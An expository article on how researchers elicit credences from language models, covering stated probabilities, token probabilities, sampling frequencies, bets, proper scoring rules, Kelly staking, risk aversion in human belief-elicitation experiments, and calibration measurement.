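# Eliciting credences from language models: stated probabilities and bets

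## Credences and the two ways of asking for them

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, usually written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6 thinks rain somewhat more likely than not. Researchers have two main ways of getting a credence from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can ask the model for a probability, or they can offer it a bet (or some other choice with stakes) and infer its credence from what it chooses. If the model has a definite credence and acts on it, both methods should give the same number.

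A language model's stated probabilities and its bets may not match. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, consider a hypothetical model that puts the probability of an event at 60% but turns down a user's offer of a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one point if it does not. They ask whether the refusal would show that the model had no coherent belief in the first place.

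The refusal looks odd because at 60% the bet is worth 0.8 points on average. If the event has probability p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so it breaks even when p is one third. More generally, a bet that wins r points or loses one breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1). This is the decision threshold, the probability above which taking the bet has a higher expected payoff than declining it.

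The model may have refused the bet because it has no stable belief about the event, so that one question draws out 60% and another draws out behavior that would fit 20%. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, doubt that models must have a fixed internal confidence behind their decisions. A milder version of this idea is that the stated number varies by chance, because models generate text by a partly random process. A second run might have given 50% or 70%, but the number would have to drop below 33% before refusing the bet became the better choice, so ordinary random variation doesn't explain the refusal.

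The model might also be risk-averse, which Smolin and Wilder acknowledge could make cautious betting rational. But it would have to be very risk-averse, since refusing at 60% makes sense only if a lost point counts for more than three times as much as a gained one. Or the model might avoid gambling itself. If training has taught it to steer people away from wagers, it may decline anything that looks like one, whatever the odds. Smolin and Wilder tested this by offering the same payoffs without calling them a bet. The weaker models often acted only at a higher probability in the betting version, while the strongest showed little difference between the two versions.

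Bad arithmetic is the most mundane explanation and the easiest to test. Before their main experiment, Pal and colleagues offered seven models bets on a fair coin at lopsided prices, where the right probability is obvious. Six of the seven always backed the correct side. A model can also calculate correctly but use the wrong payoffs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the ones the user had specified.

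Finally, the problem may be the stated 60%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a stated probability could have no connection to anything else the model writes or does. Models also seem to write some numbers more readily than others. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, asked four Llama and Qwen models to rate sentences from 0 to 100, and the ratings bunched around particular values. The ratings still varied with the content of the sentences, so they weren't meaningless, but a stated 60% deserves some suspicion if the model tends to write 60.

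One refused bet fits every one of these explanations. Telling them apart takes many questions about the same event, in different forms.

### Asking for the number

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) sort the direct methods into three kinds and illustrate all three with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest way to elicit a credence is to ask the model, "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" If it replies "75%", the researcher records a credence of 0.75, called the stated probability or verbalized confidence. This method needs only the model's text, so it works on commercial models whose makers keep the internals private. Besides asking for a number, Smolin and Wilder had models choose among five answers running from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and among five ranges of probability.

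A researcher with access to a model's output probabilities can skip the written answer. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token before each step. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as *Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?*, looks up the probability of "True" in the output layer, and treats this token probability as the credence. Some of the probability usually goes to tokens that answer neither way, so Pal and colleagues divide the probability of the "yes" option by the total for "yes" and "no".

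The remaining method is repetition. The researcher asks *Who directed Fight Club?* a hundred times, in separate conversations, and counts. If 95 of the answers are Fincher, the sampling frequency is 95%. If Fincher comes up 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 and Quentin Tarantino 25, it is 40%. Keeling and Street's worry here is that the count depends partly on temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less varied. The user chooses the temperature, and it seems strange that a user could change what a model believes by turning a dial. (They suggest fixing it at the value from training, usually 1.)

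### Offering a choice

Smolin and Wilder's experiments use a medical version of the bet from the opening. Shortened, the prompt is: *You gain 2 points if this patient has chronic kidney disease and lose 1 point if not. Do you accept?* A single answer shows only whether the model's credence is above or below 33.3%, and only if the model is trying to maximize its expected points. Several bets narrow the range. Smolin and Wilder offered gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points against a loss of one, which puts the thresholds at 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that takes the 4-point bet and refuses the 2-point bet is acting as though its credence were between 20% and 33.3%.

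Letting the model choose the size of its bet might get more information from one question. A shortened prompt in the style of Pal and colleagues reads: *You have $100 and the market puts Yes at 25%. How much do you bet, and on which side?* *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) explains that a bare "Yes" looks the same whether the belief behind it is 0.55 or 0.95, whereas the stake can differ. However, how to turn a stake back into a probability depends on the bettor's goal. A bettor who cares only about expected money should stake everything or nothing, so the size of the stake adds very little.

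Penalties for errors also elicit credences, without a bet. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain under a scoring rule given in the prompt. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose 9, and abstaining score 0. Let c be the model's confidence in the claim "my answer is correct" and λ the penalty for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), which is at least zero, the score for abstaining, when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). The model therefore needs 90% confidence to answer when the penalty is 9, and about 99% when it is 100. The same reasoning applies to the kidney patient. If missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person, the model should recommend screening when its credence is above 33%, the same threshold as in the 2-point bet.

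Each of these choices depends on both how likely the model thinks the event is and how much it values each outcome, and an observer has to infer both from a single action. Experimenters who study people can usually assume that their subjects want more money. Yamin and colleagues think it is hard to justify a similar assumption about a language model, or to give one a credible incentive at all. The points and dollars in these prompts are hypothetical. Asking the model for a probability avoids the need to infer its preferences, but the model doesn't have to act on its answer.

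Philosophers have long disagreed about what a credence is, and Keeling and Street distinguish two views. On the mentalist view, credences are real mental states that help to cause behavior, so the stated 60% and the refused bet are both just evidence about a hidden state. On the behaviorist view, which is common in economics, a credence is a construct that an observer derives from a pattern of choices, so the refused bet is part of what the model's credence consists in, and the stated 60% has no special authority. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean the mentalist kind (whether models have any such states is a further question).

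### Calibration, coherence and belief-action consistency

People often call a model's probabilities "good" or "reliable" without saying which of three standards they have in mind.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. It is coherent if its probabilities fit together according to the laws of probability, regardless of outcomes. It has belief-action consistency if its bets and decisions follow from its stated probabilities.

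Incoherence can be hard to spot because each probability looks sensible on its own. In one case from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a quantity falling between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to its falling between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to its falling between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. Someone who could trade $1 tickets at these prices would buy a ticket on each narrow range, sell one on the wide range, and keep about three cents wherever the quantity landed. A set of bets that makes the other side lose whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

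A model can meet any one of these standards and fail another:

- Coherent, but not calibrated. *Dutch Books for Language Models* imagines a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. No law of probability forbids this. The forecaster is just wrong.
- Calibrated, but not coherent. A model gives 70% to ten claims, and seven of them turn out true. Among the ten are "the bill will pass" and "the bill will not pass". The record is perfect at 70%, but the probabilities of these two add up to 140%.
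- Calibrated and coherent, but not consistent in action. A model gives 60% to each of a hundred events and 40% to each one's not happening. Sixty of them happen. It refuses the two-to-one bet every time, and so forgoes 80 points.
- Consistent in action, but not calibrated. A model gives 95% to each of a hundred events and bets heavily on all of them, and half of them happen.
- Consistent in action, but not coherent. This model trades at the three prices above, and it is the one that loses the three cents.

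Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, found something close to the overconfident bettor. Models played a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and whoever captures the royal piece wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. Capturing them was sensible if those probabilities were right, but only one of the pieces was royal. These results come from a single small model, and Joshi notes that pieces which are easy to capture are less likely to be royal anyway.

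Pal and colleagues found a weak link between good calibration and consistent action across their seven models. The average rank correlation was 0.17, where 1 would mean that the better-calibrated models were always the more consistent ones. Seven models is a small sample, and the newest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a test of one standard also covers another.

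Some results that look like a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its behavior are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues describe their models as aware of their own uncertainty but unable to act on it. The models did fail to follow their stated confidence, but that confidence was also badly wrong. On the hardest of the question sets, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from about 47 to 85 percentage points, so the result doesn't show a calibrated model failing to act on its confidence.

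### Why anyone wants the number

Which standard matters depends on how the credences will be used. Someone who wants forecasts needs calibration above all. If events to which a model assigns a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, its forecasts are useful even if it would bet foolishly on those events.

A doctor deciding whether to order a test or treatment needs to know the probability of disease as well as how bad each mistake would be. Developers need the model's probabilities too, to find out what went wrong. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating questions as a burden on the patient, and these problems need different fixes. Software also needs a probability if it lets a model work alone above some level of confidence and calls in a human below it.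 Such rules should be used with care, because every model tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* overestimated its own chances of success.

Calibration is not enough for a test of honesty. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, so a test for lying needs independent evidence of what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder observe that MASK, a benchmark that measures lying in models, rests on the premise that models have beliefs researchers can elicit. A model's calibrated probabilities might not reflect such beliefs. Keeling and Street cite an earlier warning that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

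People also ask chatbots moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat or to break a promise to a dying relative. A model with a credence of 0.55 that eating meat is wrong should not write as though the question were settled. A credence in a moral claim or an ethical theory is called a moral credence.

Every method above has problems with moral claims because no event settles them. We can see whether it rains or wait for the kidney patient's blood test, but nothing will reveal whether eating meat is wrong. Researchers therefore can't measure calibration by counting how many of a model's 70% moral claims came true, and a bet on such a claim can never pay out. They can still check coherence, since the probabilities that eating meat is wrong and that it isn't must add up to one, but the stock-market dogmatist shows how little coherence guarantees. They can also compare a model's moral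 credences with its choices. If it gives 60% to the claim that eating meat is wrong and then recommends steak, the two may be inconsistent. But the bet at the start had specified payoffs, and the choice to recommend steak does not. To get a figure like that bet's 33% to compare with the 60%, someone must first decide how bad eating meat would be if it is wrong and how much is lost by giving it up if it isn't.

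## Why scoring rules and bets should reveal a probability

Suppose a ticket pays 100 liras if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise, and someone values it at 30 liras. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, calls 0.30 that person's betting ratio for the event and treats it as a measure of how strongly they believe the event will happen. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held that probabilities are always degrees of belief.

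A buying price alone would be poor evidence of what someone thinks a ticket is worth, because a person who values it at 50 liras may offer only 30 to get a bargain. De Finetti therefore has the person name one ratio and accept bets on either side of it, so naming 0.30 commits them to buy or sell the ticket for 30 liras. If they think the ticket is worth 50 liras and name 0.30, another player can buy it from them, and they expect to lose 20 liras. If they name 0.70, another player can sell it to them for 20 liras more than they think it is worth. They expect to break even on both sides only if they name 0.50.

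The ratio must also hold for bets of any size, whether 3 liras against 10 or 300 against 1,000. De Finetti acknowledges that real bettors need an upper limit, but he omits it because it doesn't affect his argument. The limit matters a lot when the method is used on real people, because few would risk 30,000 liras as readily as 3.

De Finetti himself was interested in whether a person's ratios are consistent with each other. If someone's ratios for winning, drawing and losing a match are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, a competitor can buy all three tickets for 90 liras and collect 100 whatever the result. Avoiding this kind of guaranteed loss, called a Dutch book, requires the ratios to add up to one. This requirement doesn't explain why someone would set the ratio for a win at 0.40, which De Finetti regards as a separate, psychological question.

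The British philosopher Frank Ramsey took a similar approach to degrees of belief in the 1920s. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to his essay "Truth and Probability", he gave up the essay's psychological reading of subjective probability. He instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility, where utility measures how much someone values an outcome. On this reading, which is close to the behaviorist view of credences, a credence of 0.30 is the number that makes someone's choices consistent as attempts to get what they value.

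### Scoring a stated probability

A plain question has a different weakness. Someone who gains nothing from a good answer has little reason to think hard about it, and may have reasons to shade it. A scoring rule attaches a payoff to the answer. The speaker states a probability, everyone waits to see whether the event happens, and the rule turns the two into a score. The rule is proper if speakers get their best expected score, judged by their own credence, when they report that credence. (Yamin and colleagues cite Savage, 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery, 2007, for such rules.)

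The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the speaker's credence and r the report. The speaker expects to lose (1 − r)² with probability p, and r² with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The speaker's expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where p is their credence and r is the probability they report. The first term comes from the speaker's own uncertainty, and no report can change it. The second is the loss added by misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. A speaker with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by saying 0.7, 0.25 by saying 0.9 and 0.30 by saying 1. Understating a credence adds as much expected loss as overstating it by the same amount, so saying 0.5 also loses 0.25 on average.

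If the loss is the plain difference between report and outcome, without the squaring, a speaker can do better by exaggerating. The expected loss for a credence p and a report r is then p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which at a credence of 0.7 comes to 0.7 − 0.4r. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.42, while a report of 1 has the lowest, 0.30. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) note in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* that, under a linear rule of this kind, people who care only about their expected payoff should report 0 or 100%, depending on which side of one half their credence lies.

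The logarithmic rule is proper too. Its loss is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which holds only at r = p. The speaker with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose about 0.61 by reporting it and 0.76 by reporting 0.9. Reporting 1 carries a 30% chance of an infinite loss, whereas the Brier loss is never more than 1.

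The choice between the Brier and logarithmic rules matters most for rare events. If someone thinks a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance but reports 1 in 100, the Brier penalty for this tenfold exaggeration is only 0.000081. The logarithmic penalty is about 0.0067, roughly eighty times larger. For a small error near one half, it is only about twice the Brier penalty. Harrison and colleagues mention insurance against unlikely but costly events as a case where researchers almost always need very small probabilities.

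### A scoring rule is a menu of bets

Anyone who answers under a proper scoring rule is choosing among bets. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked people how likely it was that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and paid them with a chance of winning $8. Someone who reported a probability q for red had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of the prize if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. In both cases, the chance is one minus the Brier score. The first three columns below show some of the available reports and their chances of winning. The last two show what each row adds to the row above it.

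| Report for red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Change from the row above | Step breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | | |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | +9 if red, −11 if blue | 55% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | +7 if red, −13 if blue | 65% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | +5 if red, −15 if blue | 75% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | +3 if red, −17 if blue | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | +1 if red, −19 if blue | 95% |

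Each step down the table is a small bet on red, at a worse price than the last. A person with a credence of 0.7 should accept the bets that break even at 55% and 65%, refuse the one that breaks even at 75%, and so stop at a report of 70%. If the steps are very small, each step's break-even point is the report at which it occurs. The report where the person stops is then the price at which they stop buying bets, which is de Finetti's betting ratio.

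Absolute error fails because it offers the same odds at every step. Raising the stated probability of red by ten points always adds 10 to the score if the urn is red and subtracts 10 if it is blue, so anyone who thinks red is more likely than blue expects to do best by reporting 100%. The logarithmic rule offers the same odds as the Brier score, which get worse as the stated probability rises. It differs in the size of the bets, which become very large near 0 and 1, so it penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily.

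Smolin and Wilder's four bets on kidney disease were a short menu of the same kind, offered one item at a time.

Proper scoring rules and bets must reveal the same probability for an agent that maximizes its expected payoff. If its credence in a claim is 0.6, it reports 0.6 under the scoring rule and buys a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true at any price up to 60 cents.

### What the size of a stake reveals

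Suppose a bettor with a credence of 0.6 can choose how much to stake at even odds, where a ticket paying $1 costs 50 cents. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of their wealth ends up with 1 + f times their starting wealth after a win and 1 − f times after a loss.

A bettor with a credence of 0.6 who stakes a fraction f of their money at even odds expects to end up with 0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f times what they started with. This grows with f, so a bettor who cares only about expected money stakes everything. They would also stake everything at a credence of 0.51 or 0.99.

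A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth is more careful, because losing everything is infinitely bad on that scale. With a credence of 60% at even odds, they choose the fraction f of their wealth to stake by maximizing 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f). The best f satisfies 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so they stake 20%. In general, a bettor with credence p stakes 2p − 1 at even odds, and (p − q)/(1 − q) at a price of q per $1 ticket, if p is above q. This rule is called the Kelly criterion. An observer who knows that a bettor follows it can calculate the credence exactly from the stake. At even odds, a 20% stake means a credence of 60%, and an 80% stake means 90%.

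To infer a credence from a stake, the observer has to know how cautious the bettor is. Economists often measure caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as wealth grows. The coefficient is 0 for someone who cares only about expected money and 1 for the logarithmic bettor. If someone with a coefficient of 2 has a credence of 60% in winning an even-money bet, the best stake, as a fraction f of wealth, satisfies 0.6/(1 + f)² = 0.4/(1 − f)², so (1 + f)/(1 − f) = √1.5, or about 1.22, and the stake is about 10%. An observer who assumed logarithmic utility would read that stake as a credence of 55%. An observer who assumed a coefficient of 2 when the bettor was logarithmic would make the opposite error, reading a 20% stake as a credence of 69% when the bettor's credence is 60%.

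A logarithmic bettor's stake also depends on what counts as their wealth. Suppose the bettor has $900 in the bank, and an experimenter gives them another $100 and lets them bet only that. With a credence of 0.6, they would like to stake $200, which is 20% of their total $1,000, so they bet the whole $100. They would do the same at any credence above 0.55.

### Taking risk aversion out of the payment

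A scoring rule is a menu of bets, so risk aversion distorts reports under it too. Harrison and colleagues give the example of a person with a moderately risk-averse utility function who faces the Brier (or quadratic) rule. This person does best by reporting 0.66 when their credence is 0.7, and 0.34 when it is 0.3. A sufficiently risk-averse person reports 0.5 whatever they believe, because that report pays the same either way. Harrison and colleagues also cite systematic evidence that people act as if they were risk-averse even at small laboratory stakes, which economists once hoped would avoid the problem.

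One way to correct for people's attitudes to risk is to measure them with separate gambles and adjust the reports afterwards. Another is to pay in lottery tickets. In the version Harrison and colleagues tested, a person who reports a 30% chance of red earns 51 points if red comes up and 91 if it doesn't. The person then rolls two ten-sided dice for a number up to 100, and wins $50 if the roll is no higher than their points.

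This works because the person can only win $50 or nothing. Someone may value the second $25 much less than the first, but they never have to choose between $25 and a gamble. Their report only affects their chance of winning the $50, so if they prefer $50 to nothing, they should make that chance as high as possible. The chance is their expected score divided by 100, and under the quadratic rule it is highest when they report honestly. Harrison and colleagues prove that the method also works for some people who distort probabilities, such as by treating a 1% chance as 5%. These people must prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, and be able to combine their uncertainty about the event and the dice into one overall chance of winning.

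In their experiment, students watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin for ten turns and then reported how likely a red draw was. The rule paid 68 of the students in dollars, up to $50, and another 70 in chances of winning $50. If risk aversion pulls reports towards the middle, the students paid in dollars should have stayed closer to 50%, and they did. Their reports were 14.2 points from 50% on average, against 18.7 for the students paid in chances. The students paid in chances were also somewhat more accurate, missing the true share of red balls by 12.8 points on average, against 15.2 for those paid in dollars. The effect is modest, and one of the tests for it fails unless the analysis leaves out a session in which the cage was close to half red, where the theory predicts little difference. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, generalized the method and also found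 that it brought predictions closer to the true probability.

Another repair compares the bet with a lottery whose odds are known. The person states a number r, and the experimenter then draws a number x at random between 0 and 1. If x is above r, the person plays a lottery that wins the prize with probability x. Otherwise, they win the prize if the event happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 but reports 0.9. If x is 0.8, they get a bet that they think has a 70% chance of winning, when they could have had a lottery with an 80% chance. If they instead report 0.5 and x is 0.6, they get a lottery with a 60% chance when they could have had the bet. Only an honest report of 0.7 avoids both mistakes, because it gives them the lottery exactly when x is above their credence.

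The algebra resembles that of the Brier score. The chance of winning is pr + (1 − r²)/2, which equals (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2, so a misreport lowers this chance by half as much as it does under the lottery-ticket version of the quadratic rule. Again there is only one prize, so the curve of the person's utility for money does not matter. Harrison and colleagues list a procedure by Karni (2009) among those that need no correction for risk attitudes. In their own tests, they avoided some designs of this family because they doubted methods that rely on people pricing gambles correctly against a random draw.

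Both repairs assume that the prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. A farmer who would be desperate for $50 after a drought might bet on drought without thinking it likely.

### What people do when they see the payoffs

Economists have good evidence that paying people for their beliefs helps. Danz and colleagues summarize earlier work in which proper incentives outperformed improper ones, and both outperformed no incentives. Many economists came to favor paying in lottery tickets. But people paid this way still seemed to give answers too close to the middle, and risk aversion over money could no longer explain why.

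To find out why, Danz and colleagues chose a case where they knew the honest answer. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that the computer would pick the red urn, say 8 in 10, and then asked for the chance that it had done so. The payoffs were those in the table above, and the versions of the experiment differed only in how much the students learned about them. Each version had three sessions of about 20 students, with ten rounds per session.

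In the main version, the researchers told the students that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning, and showed them what each possible answer would pay. Many students still gave a number other than the one they had just read, usually one nearer 50%. In *Belief Elicitation*, an earlier version of the study, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) put the error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. When the researchers kept the same payoffs but didn't display them, false reports were much rarer and no longer tended towards 50%.

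So the students understood the question, and seeing the payoffs made their answers worse. Another group started without the numbers but saw at the end of each round which lotteries they had earned. At first they gave false reports at the same low rate as the uninformed group, but over the rounds their rate rose to that of the informed group.

The table suggests why seeing the numbers tempts students to misreport. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 70% gives up 5 percentage points in the chance of winning $8 if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. That looks like a good trade, but red is four times as likely as blue, so on average the student gives up 4 points to gain 3. The net loss is 1 percentage point, worth eight cents. Such a small loss can't fully explain the misreporting, because the students who never saw the numbers faced the same incentives and mostly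 reported the truth.

Some of the error came from difficulty in combining the two chances. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator that combined them, the pull towards the middle disappeared, although false reports remained common. In the most direct test, the researchers showed people the pairs of chances, told them how likely red was, and asked which pair they wanted, without asking what they believed. A large majority failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and their choices again leaned towards the middle.

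This is compatible with Harrison and colleagues' finding that tickets worked better than dollars. Danz and colleagues compared tickets with visible payoffs to tickets with hidden ones, and found that hiding the payoffs worked better. Their results undermine the assumption that people combine the chances correctly and then choose the largest, which the theory of lottery tickets depends on.

The task is somewhat artificial, since the students only had to repeat a number they had read. But the researchers found similar patterns when the students had to work out their credences from balls drawn from the urn. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the center in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*. They checked the analysis using the original data and did not run a second experiment.

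The bias can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund, which had found that men were more overconfident than women about how they would rank in a tournament, and that this helped to explain why more men entered. The new study found the same thing when participants weren't shown the payoffs. When they were, the gap in reported confidence disappeared, though men still entered more often. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

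### Payoffs that exist only in the prompt

Language models are easier subjects than students in one respect. Asking people what they believe can change what they do next, and an experimenter can't make a student forget a question before asking another. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a model for its belief and its decision in separate conversations, so the model can't see in one what it wrote in the other.

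The incentives are harder to carry over to language models, because the stakes in a prompt are hypothetical. Lottery tickets work on anyone who wants the prize, but a model that never receives the $50 has no obvious reason to prefer a 96% chance of winning it to a 36% chance. Yamin and colleagues therefore look for tests of a model's stated beliefs that don't assume any particular utility function.

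The same problem affects scoring rules. Telling a model that its answer will receive a Brier score adds a sentence to the prompt, but the model loses nothing if the score is bad. Training is different, since a developer can use the score to change the model. Spelling out the payoffs could also do harm, as it did with the students, and only experiments on models can show whether it does.

One reply is that the prompt can tell the model what to maximize. An investment manager can follow a client's instructions without wanting the client's money for herself, and her trades still show what she expects to happen. Similarly, a researcher can tell a model to maximize its expected points, or to maximize the expected logarithm of its final wealth and say what its wealth is. If the model complies, the formulas apply again. Under the logarithmic objective, staking 20% of its wealth at even odds then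 means a credence of 60%, whatever the model might otherwise have preferred.

Researchers can check whether the model follows the betting instruction. They can describe a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, offer even odds, ask for the stake that maximizes expected log wealth, and see whether the answer is 20%. This is a harder test than Pal and colleagues' coin bets, where a model only had to back the right side. If a model stakes 20% on the coin but only 10% on an election outcome to which it also assigns 60%, general caution and bad arithmetic become much less plausible explanations for the smaller stake.

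However, the more exactly the prompt states the goal, the easier it is for a model to write down a probability, such as 60%, and put it into the formula. Separate conversations don't prevent this, because the model can produce the probability again when it bets. The resulting 20% stake would agree perfectly with its stated probability. This is good for anyone who wants a model's decisions to follow from its forecasts, but it makes the bet less useful as independent evidence of what the model believes, because the stake is just calculated from the stated probability.

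## Experiments that ask the model for a probability

If a model can calculate its bets from its stated probabilities, it matters a lot how good those probabilities are. Researchers usually check by asking a model hundreds of questions with known answers, getting a probability for each answer, and comparing those probabilities with how often the model was right. The results depend heavily on how the researchers get the probabilities.

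### Getting a number in words

A typical prompt asks for an answer and a number together. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses four-choice questions, and models must answer each with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as certainty and gives 25 as the right number for a pure guess. A program then extracts the number from the reply, and it needs a rule for replies it can't read, such as refusals. *ConfidenceBench* counts these as random answers with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

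The prompt must make clear what the number refers to. If a model answers "no" to "Will the bill pass?" and is 90% sure, it should write 90 when asked for its confidence in its answer and 10 when asked for the probability that the bill will pass. A model that confuses the two may report a 90% chance that the bill will pass instead of 10%.

Stated probabilities also bunch at round values. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025), in *Out of the (Black)Box*, had GPT-4 classify financial news as positive or negative and give its confidence. In 85% of cases, its confidence was exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Bunched answers can still be consistent. The ratings that Orth and colleagues collected also bunched, but when they repeated each question five times, the answers agreed closely, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement).

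If the model writes its answer before its confidence, the confidence can depend on which answer it happened to write. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4, which chose its answers partly at random, stated higher confidence after a positive answer, even when they controlled for the prompt. Reversing the confidence scale also badly disrupted the stated numbers.

### Reading the output layer

To get a token probability, the researcher writes a prompt that stops where the answer should begin, such as *Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False? Answer:*. Suppose the output layer gives 0.48 to "True", 0.12 to "False", and 0.40 to all other tokens. The normalized probability of "True" is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. The researcher needs only one run and gets a precise value instead of a round number.

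Normalizing assumes that the missing 0.40 would have split between true and false in the same proportion as the rest. It might not, if much of it belongs to tokens that begin replies like "This is false". Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, discuss the same problem with a coin toss, where "heads" competes with "the coin landed on heads" although both describe the same outcome. Researchers can add up the probabilities of different wordings, but it's unclear how to count a reply like "probably heads".

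Another difficulty is that a model that reasons before answering has usually settled on an answer by the time it states one, so the next token is nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) attribute the inflated token probabilities in their experiments to this. Companies also often withhold the token probabilities of their strongest models.

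### Counting repeated answers

Sampling works without access to the output layer, but the researcher has to group replies that mean the same thing ("Fincher" and "David Fincher") before counting them.

A precise estimate takes many runs. Five runs can only give 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If a model would give an answer 70% of the time in the long run, the estimate is typically off by about 20 percentage points with five runs and still by about 5 with a hundred. The method measures how often the model repeats an answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right. For example, a model that has learned a false date may give it every time.

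Low temperatures hide uncertainty too. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, set the temperature to 0 and found that only about 1% of answers changed between runs, so nearly every sampling frequency would be 0 or 100%.

Researchers can combine sampling with stated probabilities by asking the model for a probability several times and averaging the results. Damani and colleagues did this for fixed answers and got only a modest improvement, because the repeated probabilities were similar.

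### Early results

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had language models label answers as true or false and used the probability of the label as a measure of confidence. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, writes that they found larger models to be better calibrated on factual questions. Also in 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target.

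In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models, which developers train further on human ratings of their replies, gave stated probabilities that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Stated confidence could still be unreliable. Xiong and colleagues found that models were often overconfident when they stated their confidence, although more capable models tended to do better.

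In an extreme case, Pawitan and Holmes gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 250 questions about logical fallacies. Both models reported 100% confidence in every answer but got roughly a third of them wrong.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins, often ten, by stated confidence, and measure the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They average these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If the answers in one bin have an average confidence of 90% and 70% of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.20.

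A model that gets 70% of questions right and gives a probability of 70% every time has a calibration error of zero, even though its probabilities don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. This model gets 0.5, the same as if it had assigned its probabilities at random.

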